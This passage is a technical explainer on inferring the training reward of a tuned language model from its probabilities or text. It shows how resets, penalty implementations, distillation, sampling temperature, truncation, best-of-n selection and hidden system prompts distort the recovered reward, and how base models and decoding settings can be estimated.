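If the reward and β stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it. After k rounds,

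π_k ∝ π_0·exp(k·r/β).

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is also the optimum of a single round with strength β/k. An analyst who knows β and the starting model but not the number of resets recovers rewards k times too large. Using the last reference instead of the starting model would give the right scale, but developers seldom release that intermediate checkpoint.

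Some methods move the reference at every iteration. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss named after the Kimi models, which anchors each update to the current policy π_t. The loss is the average of

((1/η)·log(π/π_t) − r + b)²,

where η is a step size and b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. With the right b, the minimum is proportional to π_t·exp(η·r). After T iterations, the policy would be proportional to π_0·exp(ηT·r), so 1/(ηT) takes the place of β and shrinks for as long as training continues.

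A lemma in that paper splits the loss into two parts. If the baseline b is instead the average reward under the current policy, the loss equals the variance of (1/η)·log(π/π_t) − r plus the square of KL(π_t‖π)/η. The second part pulls the new policy back towards π_t, so even perfect minimization changes the policy less than the formula predicts.

#### Same optimum, different model

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets amount to a weaker penalty. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. Training used a separate reward model fitted to the gold model's preferences. They trained one one-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets at β = 0.3 and another without resets at β = 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, when theory predicts they should match, the two models scored about the same on the training reward. The model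 with resets scored much higher on the gold reward.

No fixed β matched the results with resets, nor did a schedule that lowered β to β/i in round i. With tuned settings, the gold model preferred the Pythia model's summaries to the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent without. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the optimization path, which with resets leads to regions where small changes to the weights matter less.

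But resets made no real difference for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (82.0 against 82.5 per cent), and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, they did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the two larger models. The Pythia result is still a problem for reward recovery. Two models with the same training reward and the same theoretical optimum behaved differently, so at least one had not reached that optimum. Inverting both with the correct effective strength would return two different rewards.

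### How widely β varies

Published values of β vary widely, so a typical one is hard to guess. Among academic GRPO runs, *DeepTool* (2026) uses 0, *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses 0.1. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tests 0.04 and describes it as the value originally used in TRL, a popular training library. A log ratio of 1 nat corresponds to a reward 1,000 times larger at the largest of these values than at the smallest non-zero one. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.03 and 0.15 for ordinary training, but between 0.2 and 0.5 with resets.

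Some methods change β during the run, so the analyst can't look up a single correct value. *FG-ExPO* (2026) sets β from the model's average accuracy on the current batch, loosening the penalty on hard batches and tightening it on easy ones. The same prompt can then have a different β each time it comes up, depending on the other prompts in the batch, and β tends to rise as the model improves. If the policy kept up with every change, its final log ratios would reflect the last values of β, but if it lags behind, they reflect a mixture of values that depends on the learning rate.

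#### Group normalization

GRPO changes the effective strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward even when β is fixed. Yao and colleagues show that, for rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within a group multiplies the reward's effect on training by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct responses to that prompt, and leaves the KL term unscaled. At a pass rate of 50 per cent the factor is 2, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05. At 99 per cent the factor is about 10, so the same β acts like about 0.01.

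According to Yao and colleagues, training with large groups maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) minus the penalty, where p is the probability of a correct response. The slope of this function becomes infinite as p approaches 1. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 30 per cent of the time, then for any β up to 1 the objective keeps rising until every response is correct. The optimum is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, so the log ratio of a wrong response is minus infinity. This optimum is the same for every β in that range, so the analyst can't recover β from it. Without normalization, β = 0.1 would put the log ratios of right and wrong responses exactly 10 nats apart, and the analyst could calculate β from that gap.

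#### Entropy bonuses

Developers sometimes also reward the policy for staying varied, by adding λ times its entropy to the objective. Since the entropy is the average of −log π, the penalties combine into

(β + λ)·log π − β·log π_ref,

averaged over the policy's responses. The optimum is

π ∝ π_ref^(β/(β+λ))·exp(r/(β+λ)).

The effective strength is β + λ, and the effective reference is a flattened version of π_ref, one of the tempered references that Wang and colleagues study.

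With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the effective strength is 0.11 and the exponent is 0.909. This looks harmless. But an analyst who knows π_ref and β and overlooks the bonus recovers

r̂ = 0.909·r − 0.0091·log π_ref + a constant per prompt.

The second term favours responses that are improbable under the reference, and long responses are always improbable. If the reference gives each token an average log-probability of −0.5, a 400-token response gains 1.82 units and a 100-token response gains 0.45. The analyst would find a 1.4-unit preference for the longer response, produced entirely by a bonus one-tenth the size of β.

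### Where the penalty enters the calculation

Two recipes with the same β and reference can still train towards different optima, because developers implement the penalty differently. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO implementations commonly estimate it at each sampled token with a formula called K3,

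u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π.

Its average is the correct KL divergence, but its gradient isn't the gradient of that divergence. Yao and colleagues show that the loss pushes each sampled token with weight 1 − u. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). For a response that consists of a single choice, the optimum then satisfies

r = −β·π_ref/π + a constant per prompt,

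which is another case of the f-divergence inversion.

In the shop example with β = 1, training with this loss would give the model probabilities of about (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). The ordinary inversion then recovers reward gaps of 0.55 and 1.34, although both true gaps are 1. The ranking is still correct, but "Yes, certainly" seems much better than "Yes, probably", which seems only a little better than "No".

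Longer responses bring a further error. An early token changes the context for later tokens, and so affects their penalties. A penalty in the loss ignores this effect, even if it uses the exact KL divergence at each token. The log ratios of a response then add up to r/β, plus a constant, plus the KL divergences at each token position. If the shop model chooses one word at a time, answers that begin with "Yes" involve an extra choice, which adds 0.12 to their log ratios. Over hundreds of tokens, these additions create another spurious preference for length in the recovered reward.

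The implementation of the KL penalty affects performance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for 150 steps with β = 0.1, using several versions of the penalty. The versions with correct gradients performed similarly and always outperformed the version that used K3 in the loss. An analyst therefore needs to know the form of the penalty as well as β.

### Training without a KL penalty

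Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes it "as a common practice", because removing it allows less restricted updates and did not destabilize training or lead to over-optimization. It cites GLM-4.5, another open model, as precedent. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also drops the penalty, according to *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Ackermann and colleagues report that the team behind Kimi kept the penalty for stability.

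Developers have more reason to keep the KL penalty when they train with a learned reward model. In Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiments, a three-billion-parameter model won 44.2 per cent of comparisons after training without a KL penalty and 52.8 per cent after training with one. Their own method, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, raised this to 59.2 per cent. Its objective contains no reference policy, so the inversion formula doesn't apply to it.

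Without a KL penalty, as in the shop example with β = 0, the optimal policy shows only which responses earned the top reward. If every correct answer earns 1, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, no matter how it spreads probability among the correct answers. Real runs stop before reaching an optimum, so the finished model's probabilities are still informative, but they depend on the path training took and when it stopped.

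What the log ratio measures then depends on the update rule. If every step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·r) and rescales, T steps lead to π_0·exp(ηT·r), and the inversion works with β̂ = 1/(ηT). Ordinary gradient steps behave differently. For a model with one adjustable logit per response, a small step changes each logit in proportion to

π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − the average reward).

The logits of responses that were already likely change more. Starting from the shop model's reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the logits of the three answers change in the ratio −0.35 to 0.09 to 0.26. The recovered reward gaps are therefore in the ratio 0.44 to 0.17, although the true gaps are equal.

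Stopping training early can also change the order of the recovered rewards. If the reference probabilities were (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), the logit of "Yes, probably" would rise by 0.20 for every 0.07 that "Yes, certainly" gained. An early stop would then leave "Yes, probably" with the highest log ratio, even though "Yes, certainly" earned twice the reward and the analyst used the correct reference. In this simplified model, comparisons are reliable between responses that are equally likely under the reference. In a real network this holds only approximately, because all responses share the same weights.

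Clipping is not a substitute for β. In *WildTrace*, the GRPO loss stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 27.2 per cent above its value when the response was sampled, and stops pushing it down once it is 20 per cent below. These limits reset with each new batch of responses. If each of the 450 steps used a new batch, the limits would allow a token's log-probability to rise by more than 100 nats, so they are almost no guide to how far the final model is from its reference.

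Training also runs out of gradient signal before the policy reaches the optimum. *Olmo 3* discards groups in which all responses earn the same reward, because they provide no gradient. With eight responses per group, 92 per cent of groups are entirely correct at a pass rate of 99 per cent, and the same share are entirely wrong at a pass rate of 1 per cent. A small log ratio on a prompt may therefore mean that the model rarely succeeded or rarely failed during training, rather than that the developers were indifferent between the responses.

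### Merged and distilled models

Developers may also combine several tuned models into one. The inversion returns a reward for any policy, including the combined model, but that reward may not be one that anyone used in training.

No exact formula gives the reward recovered from a model made by averaging two models' weights. If the two models are close enough that logits change linearly with the weights between them, the merged model's logits at each token are the average of theirs. For one-token responses and a shared reference, the recovered reward is then the average of r_1/β_1 and r_2/β_2, up to scale. For longer responses, the probabilities are rescaled separately at every token, so this average is only approximate.

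Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate one or more teachers, is easier to analyse. DeepSeek made it the final stage of its latest open models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained specialists for different domains, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then trained a single student on the output distributions of more than ten teachers. The loss is

w_1·KL(π‖π_1) + w_2·KL(π‖π_2) + … ,

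where π_i is a teacher and w_i its weight. If the weights sum to 1 and apply to every prompt, the optimum is proportional to the teachers' probabilities raised to the powers w_i and multiplied together. Wang and colleagues call this form a logarithmic opinion pool.

The student's starting point doesn't appear in that optimum. Suppose teacher i started from ρ_i and reached its own optimum with reward r_i and strength β_i. Then

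log π = the sum of w_i·(log ρ_i + r_i/β_i) + a constant per prompt.

The right reference for inverting the student is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' starting points. Using the student's own starting checkpoint instead would introduce a reference error.

Opposing rewards can cancel out completely when a student model learns from two teachers. Suppose one shop model was trained on rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and another on rewards of 2, 1 and 0, both starting from the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with β = 1. A student that learns equally from both ends up at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the inversion returns zero for every answer, even though each teacher's rewards differed widely between answers.

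DeepSeek may avoid such conflicts by matching teachers to prompts. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the student learns mathematics from the mathematics expert and coding from the coding expert, and the training system groups samples by teacher. If each prompt has one teacher, the student's log-probabilities on mathematics reflect one reference, reward and β, and those on coding reflect others. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for its three levels of reasoning effort, with a different length penalty for each, so the preference for short answers depends on the level the user selects.

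Each specialist's reward may not have been fixed either. For tasks that a simple rule can't check, the model being trained also judged the responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved its judging at the same time. The reward for a given response could therefore change during training. No single r(x,y) would then describe what training rewarded, and the final policy would reflect some average of those changing judgments.

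### How far real runs stop from the optimum

Most published evidence on this question is indirect. Ackermann and colleagues found differences between resets and a weaker penalty, which show that real runs can miss a shared optimum by enough to change behaviour. Their gradients also kept shrinking after the reward had levelled off, and more steps before each reset generally gave better results, so a flat reward curve is a poor sign that the policy has stopped changing. They normally used 200 steps because longer intervals, such as 400, required too much computation. They deliberately stopped their AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate.

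In *PrAg-PO*, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of a GRPO run but gave lower accuracy than the paper's own method. A policy that had settled at the optimum of a KL-regularized objective should not collapse later, so the finished model depends on when the developers stopped training.

A developer could measure how far a trained policy is from the optimum. Yao and colleagues note that at the optimum, r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same for every response to a prompt. The developer could compute this quantity for several sampled responses to the same prompt and report how much it varies. If it varies much less than the rewards do, the inversion will recover the rewards accurately for those responses. The test requires the reward function, so outsiders can run it only on models from open projects that release their reward functions and checkpoints.

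### What developers disclose

Olmo 3 comes closest to what an analyst needs, because its developers released the checkpoints between stages and documented their changes to GRPO. The same documentation shows that its reinforcement learning stage had no β to recover. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the order of the stages and the form of the distillation loss, but for the specialists' reinforcement learning it refers readers to settings "closely aligned with our prior research". It says the teachers' weights typically depend on each expert's relative importance, which is too vague for a calculation.

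As of October 2026, no developer of a leading closed model appears to have published both the reference policy and the β used to train a model it currently offers. Publishing β alone would be of limited use, because an analyst would also need to know the form of the penalty, the number of resets and any later distillation. The analyst would also need the reference model's probabilities, which a developer that keeps its final weights private is unlikely to provide.

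## What can be inferred from text alone when the pipeline is unknown

Even a complete training recipe describes only the trained model, and the text that users see also depends on how the provider runs it. The provider may add instructions to the prompt, alter the model's probabilities before sampling each token, or generate several answers and show only one. Someone who collects text from the web may also unknowingly mix the output of several models.

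Let q(y|x) be the distribution of the final text. An analyst who mistakes q for the tuned policy computes β̂·log(q/π_ref), so the recovered reward includes the effects of the whole pipeline, even if the analyst has the right reference policy and KL strength. The shop examples below illustrate this with β = 1.

### Sampling temperature

Before drawing a token, a sampler usually raises the model's next-token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. T is the temperature, and values below 1 favour likely tokens. Because the sampler rescales at every token, the probability of a whole response becomes

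q(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/T) / (Z_1·Z_2·…),

as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. Z_t is the sum of π(a|s)^(1/T) over all possible next tokens a, so it depends on the text so far. If training reached its optimum, the recovered reward is

r̂ = (β̂/(βT))·r + β̂·(1/T − 1)·log π_ref − β̂·Σ log Z_t + a constant per prompt.

The first term rescales the true reward, and the second is the error from a tempered reference that Wang and colleagues study. A third error, the sum over Z_t, appears only in responses longer than one token. When T is below 1, −log Z_t is never negative and is largest where the next token is most uncertain, so a response gets a bonus at every uncertain position.

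With T = 0.5, the tuned shop model produces the following text, again choosing "No" or "Yes" first:

| Response | Share of text | 2r | log π_ref | −Σ log Z_t | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.045 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.35 | −2.40 |
| "Yes, probably" | 0.223 | 2 | −1.20 | 0.96 | −0.30 |
| "Yes, certainly" | 0.732 | 4 | −1.61 | 0.96 | 1.30 |

The recovered gaps are 2.10 and 1.59, although the true gaps are equal. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because it would keep equal gaps equal. Shaping can't explain it either, because it adds the same total to every response to a prompt. Here the path through the response adds 0.35 to "No" and 0.96 to both "Yes" answers, only because "Yes" requires a second choice.

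According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), lowering the temperature is often mistaken for raising each response's probability to a power. In the paper's example, one opening token has a single continuation, with probability 0.40, and another has two, with probability 0.25 each. (These sum to only 0.90, but the comparison depends only on their ratios.) Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives the openings weights of 0.16 and 0.125, which favours the first. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the total for each opening, giving 0.16 and 0.25, which favours the second. In a similar example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the more uncertain token get 21.3 per cent of the probability when whole-response probabilities are squared and 30.8 per cent at a temperature of 0.5.

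An analyst who knows T therefore can't fix the problem by multiplying log q by T, because the sum over Z_t would remain, and computing it requires the model's full next-token probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about sampling, where matching whole-response sharpening at any one token requires information about all possible continuations.

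Sampling the reference model at the same temperature partly corrects this. The log π_ref term then cancels, and the path-dependent sum reduces to the difference between the two models' values. In the shop example, the gaps become 1.96 and 2.00, close to twice the true gaps. The correction works less well if training made the tuned model's next-token distribution much more concentrated than the reference model's.

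### Truncation

Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Any response that contains an excluded token has probability zero, so its recovered reward is minus infinity.

With p = 0.8, the shop service never outputs "No", because "Yes" alone has a probability of 0.82 as the first token. The analyst would conclude that the developers had forbidden "No", although the tuned model gives that answer 18 per cent of the time. The gap between the two "Yes" answers is still exactly 1, because the sampler rescales both by the same factor.

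*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for ChatGPT, which returned only 14 of the 20 numbers when repeatedly asked to roll a twenty-sided die. Truncation is a much more plausible explanation than an unbounded penalty on the other six numbers, but the paper cautions that such gaps could also have other causes, such as the training data.

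Samples alone can't show whether a response is excluded or just rare. If "No" is missing from 1,000 samples, its probability is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This puts its log ratio below −5.1 but sets no lower limit.

Truncation also distorts the inferred rewards of the responses that survive. At each step, the sampler divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. With p = 0.9, this raises each token's log-probability by up to 0.105 nats, or up to 42 nats over 400 tokens. The increase differs between responses because it depends on how much probability the sampler discarded at each step.

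### Best-of-n selection

A provider can also generate n responses, score them with a reward model and return the best. A response wins if the other n − 1 all score lower. If F(r) is the share of the model's responses that score below r, and ties are negligible, the probability of a response becomes n·F(r)^(n−1) times its original probability, a formula that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The log ratio to the original model is therefore

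(n − 1)·log F(r) + log n.

The reward enters only through F, the probability that the original model gives a lower-reward response, so changing the rewards without changing their order leaves the distribution of text the same. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive an exact version of the formula for separate responses with distinct rewards. It simplifies to (F + π)^n − F^n, where π is the response's original probability and n is the number of answers sampled. If the shop service takes the best of four answers from the untuned model, it says "No" 6 per cent of the time, "Yes, probably" 35 per cent and "Yes, certainly" 59 per cent. The recovered reward gaps between successive answers are 2.23 and 0.94. They would be the same whether the actual rewards were 0, 1 and 100 or 0, 99 and 100.

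For longer responses, the spacing between log ratios depends only on rank. With n = 16, moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile of the reward raises the log ratio by 10.4 nats, while moving from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.15. An analyst who mistook these differences for reward gaps would conclude that the developers cared a great deal about avoiding the worst answers and very little about finding the best ones.

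Reward sizes don't affect the overall statistics either. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that, for any continuous reward, the percentile ranks of the reference model's responses are uniformly distributed. Gui and colleagues show that text selected as the best of n responses has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the reference model and beats an ordinary response with probability n/(n + 1). Both values depend only on n, so an analyst might be able to estimate n.

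Two papers find that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n resembles KL-regularized training. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), the two behave roughly the same way for certain values of n and response length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by the usual formula with an effective β proportional to the spread of rewards on the prompt. Even if this approximation held, the analyst would recover each prompt's rewards only relative to their spread, so a prompt whose answers differed greatly in quality would look like one whose answers hardly differed.

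If the provider applies best-of-n to a model that RLHF has already tuned, the log ratio to π_ref equals r/β plus a selection term, up to a constant. The analyst sees only this sum, and the selection scorer may measure something quite different from the training reward. A filter that discards flagged answers and draws again gives those answers a reward of minus infinity and raises the reward of all the others by the same amount.

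### A hidden system prompt

Providers commonly put instructions, called a system prompt, in front of what the user types. Suppose the analyst sees the question x but not the hidden instructions h. The tuned model responds to both, so the recovered reward is

r̂ = (β̂/β)·r + β̂·log(π_ref(y|h,x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant per prompt,

where r is the reward for responding with y to h and x together. The middle term is a reference error, even though the analyst has the right reference model. It measures how much the instructions alone would have changed that model's answers, so following them looks like something the developers rewarded.

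For example, suppose the shop's owner tells the model to avoid firm promises. The reference model then gives its three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the tuned model gives them 0.24, 0.58 and 0.18. An analyst who compares the tuned model's probabilities with the reference model's usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 recovers rewards of −0.74, 0.67 and −0.12. The hedged answer appears to have the highest reward, although the developers preferred the confident one.

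In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of shift in commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked each model what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake, and inferred from its choices how much it valued being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted the inferred weights in the expected directions, and the shifts were larger than those the same instructions produce in people. These weights aren't training rewards, but an analyst who didn't know about the instructions would attribute their effect to the model's values.

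Murthy and colleagues also trained eight open models, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the dataset or the method did. A model's apparent values can therefore come largely from its starting model.

### Text from several models

If a body of text comes from several models in shares w_i, its distribution is the weighted average of theirs. When the models share a reference, the log ratio is

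log Σ_i (w_i/Z_i(x))·exp(r_i/β_i).

This stays close to the largest term, so a response scores well if at least one of the models strongly favours it. It generally doesn't equal any one model's reward or the average of their rewards.

The opposite rewards of the two shop models (0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0) cancelled out under distillation. Pooling the models' text in equal shares instead gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.23 and 0.29 and recovered rewards of −0.04, −0.25 and 0.36. "Yes, probably" has the lowest recovered reward, although neither developer ranked it last.

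Pooling several models can also look like other steps in the pipeline. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service that sends each query to a randomly chosen model could appear to use top-k sampling, even if every model always picks its most likely token.

### Identifying the base model

The analyst can try to work out the pipeline. The base model is the easiest part to identify, at least with query access to the service and a list of candidate models.

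*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent by sending random prompts to both and counting how often the first tokens of their answers match. The test flags the pair if they agree significantly more often than the suspect does with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the flagged parent–child pairs were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true pairs. Heavy fine-tuning can make it miss a true parent.

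Prompt format strongly affects the results. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested this method and three others alongside their own, *Stemma*. When they queried pretrained candidates with plain text and many of the suspects in a chat format, all four older methods performed close to chance. When they used plain text for every model, the test by Nikolić and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.988, slightly better than *Stemma*'s 0.965.

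To test whether a suspect model is related to a candidate model, *Stemma* looks for shared mistakes. It selects 40 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions on which the candidate consistently and confidently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks, then counts how often the suspect picks the same wrong answer. Across 770 pairs of public models, the method had an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. It found 93.5 per cent in a separate test that varied system prompts, decoding settings and other features of deployment.

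These error rates are low when an analyst tests a single suspected family, but false matches add up in a search. If an analyst tests 100 unrelated families, only one of which is right, a 1 per cent error rate produces about one false match on average, so a match is about as likely to be wrong as right. Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone. The test also requires the candidate's next-token scores, which rules out most closed models as candidates, and it assumes that the provider isn't trying to evade detection.

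A correct match would still identify only a family of models. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family, which can include a pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version, and fine-tuned, merged or distilled descendants. The inversion requires the exact checkpoint from which the last stage of training started. The base model that worked so poorly as a substitute reference in the Sokoban experiment by Oh and colleagues would have counted as related under this definition.

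An analyst with only a fixed collection of text can't ask these questions. A classifier can often identify which of several known models generated a passage, but not the reference model used to train it.

### Estimating decoding settings

Ippolito and colleagues estimated k by asking the model for a random item from a long list, such as adverbs, and counting how many different first words appeared. They tested four open models, each with 100 values of k between 1 and 500. The estimate was within 5 of the true value in 71 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and exactly right in at most 44 per cent.

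Estimating p is harder because the analyst has to know how likely each word was before truncation. Ippolito and colleagues took these probabilities from another model, and their estimates were less accurate when the two models differed. Their estimates for ChatGPT from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81, but they could not check this figure. The method also doesn't cover top-p combined with a changed temperature. A provider may use different settings for different users or change them without notice.

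Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates temperature from a finished text, without querying the service. The estimate is the temperature at which a scoring model would have been most likely to produce that text. For most models, it was close to the true value when the same model generated and scored the text. The method fails at very low temperatures because different temperature settings produce identical text.

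When a different model scored the text, the temperature estimates ranged from nearly as good, mainly within a model family, to uncorrelated with the true temperature. Some fine-tuned scorers consistently overestimated the temperature, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to their narrower probability distributions. By the same reasoning, an analyst who scores a tuned model's text with its broader base model would probably underestimate the temperature and mistake the effect of training for an effect of sampling. Estimates for human writing can also differ from 1, averaging 0.92 for Python code and 1.10 for jokes.

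### What log-probabilities would add

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes interfaces that return the probability of each token, or of the most likely few, from those that return only text. Zhang and colleagues designed *Stemma* in 2026 for text-only interfaces. Providers can add or withdraw access to token probabilities, so the analyst has to check what a model returns at the time of the audit.

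With token probabilities, the analyst wouldn't have to estimate q from samples, which is infeasible for any single long response. But the interface may report them after applying temperature and truncation, in which case they contain the same path-dependent sums as the text. It may also report them only for text the model has just generated, so the analyst can't score other responses. A hidden system prompt would still affect the probabilities, and they give no information about the reference.

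### Is this precise enough?

Suppose an analyst comparing two 400-token responses can accept an error of 0.5 reward units. With β̂ = 0.1, the difference between their log ratios can be wrong by at most 5 nats. Errors in the reference model accumulate over the response, so the net error can average at most 0.0125 nats per token. No provenance test comes close to guaranteeing that accuracy, because such tests show only that two models are related, not how similar their probabilities are.

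A small error in temperature could use up the same allowance. A change of temperature alters a response's log-probability by (1/T − 1) times the sum, over its tokens, of

H_t + log π(a_t|s_t),

where a_t is the chosen token and H_t is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of how uncertain the model was at that point. The sum is positive for responses made of unusually predictable tokens. If it averages 0.25 nats per token in one response and zero in the other, mistaking a temperature of 0.95 for 1 shifts the comparison by 5.3 nats.

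Large errors are much less likely with very short answers. If a multiple-choice answer is one token, the analyst would have to misjudge the reference odds by a factor of about 150 to be off by 5 nats. The analyst can also estimate the answer's probability by asking the question repeatedly, and truncation adds no path-dependent sum when comparing the options that survive it. The hidden system prompt remains a problem, and the developers may have rewarded long answers rather than single letters. Even so, forced-choice questions offer the best chance of a meaningful comparison through a text-only interface.

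### Claims that text alone can support

Text is better suited to claims about how often a feature appears relative to a stated baseline. For example, an analyst could report that a service hedged in 30 per cent of its answers to a set of questions, while a named open model, sampled at temperature 1, hedged in 20 per cent. With 1,000 answers from each, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 6 to 14 percentage points. Each answer counts once, so long answers don't widen this interval, but the report should mention their length if longer answers tend to contain more hedges.

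Such figures also set a lower limit on the KL divergence of the service's text from the baseline. Sorting responses into categories can't increase this divergence, so if hedging rises from 20 per cent in the baseline to 60 per cent in the service, the divergence is at least 0.38 nats. Repeating the measurement later with the same questions can show that the service has changed, but not whether the provider retrained the model or only edited its instructions.

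A claim that a word has become more or less common needs to name the baseline. The tuned shop model begins 82 per cent of its answers with "Yes". That is more than the 50 per cent for its true starting point, but less than the 90 per cent for the unrelated model that gives its answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. To infer what the developers rewarded from either comparison, the analyst would need to know that training started from that baseline and that nothing else in the pipeline had changed the answers.
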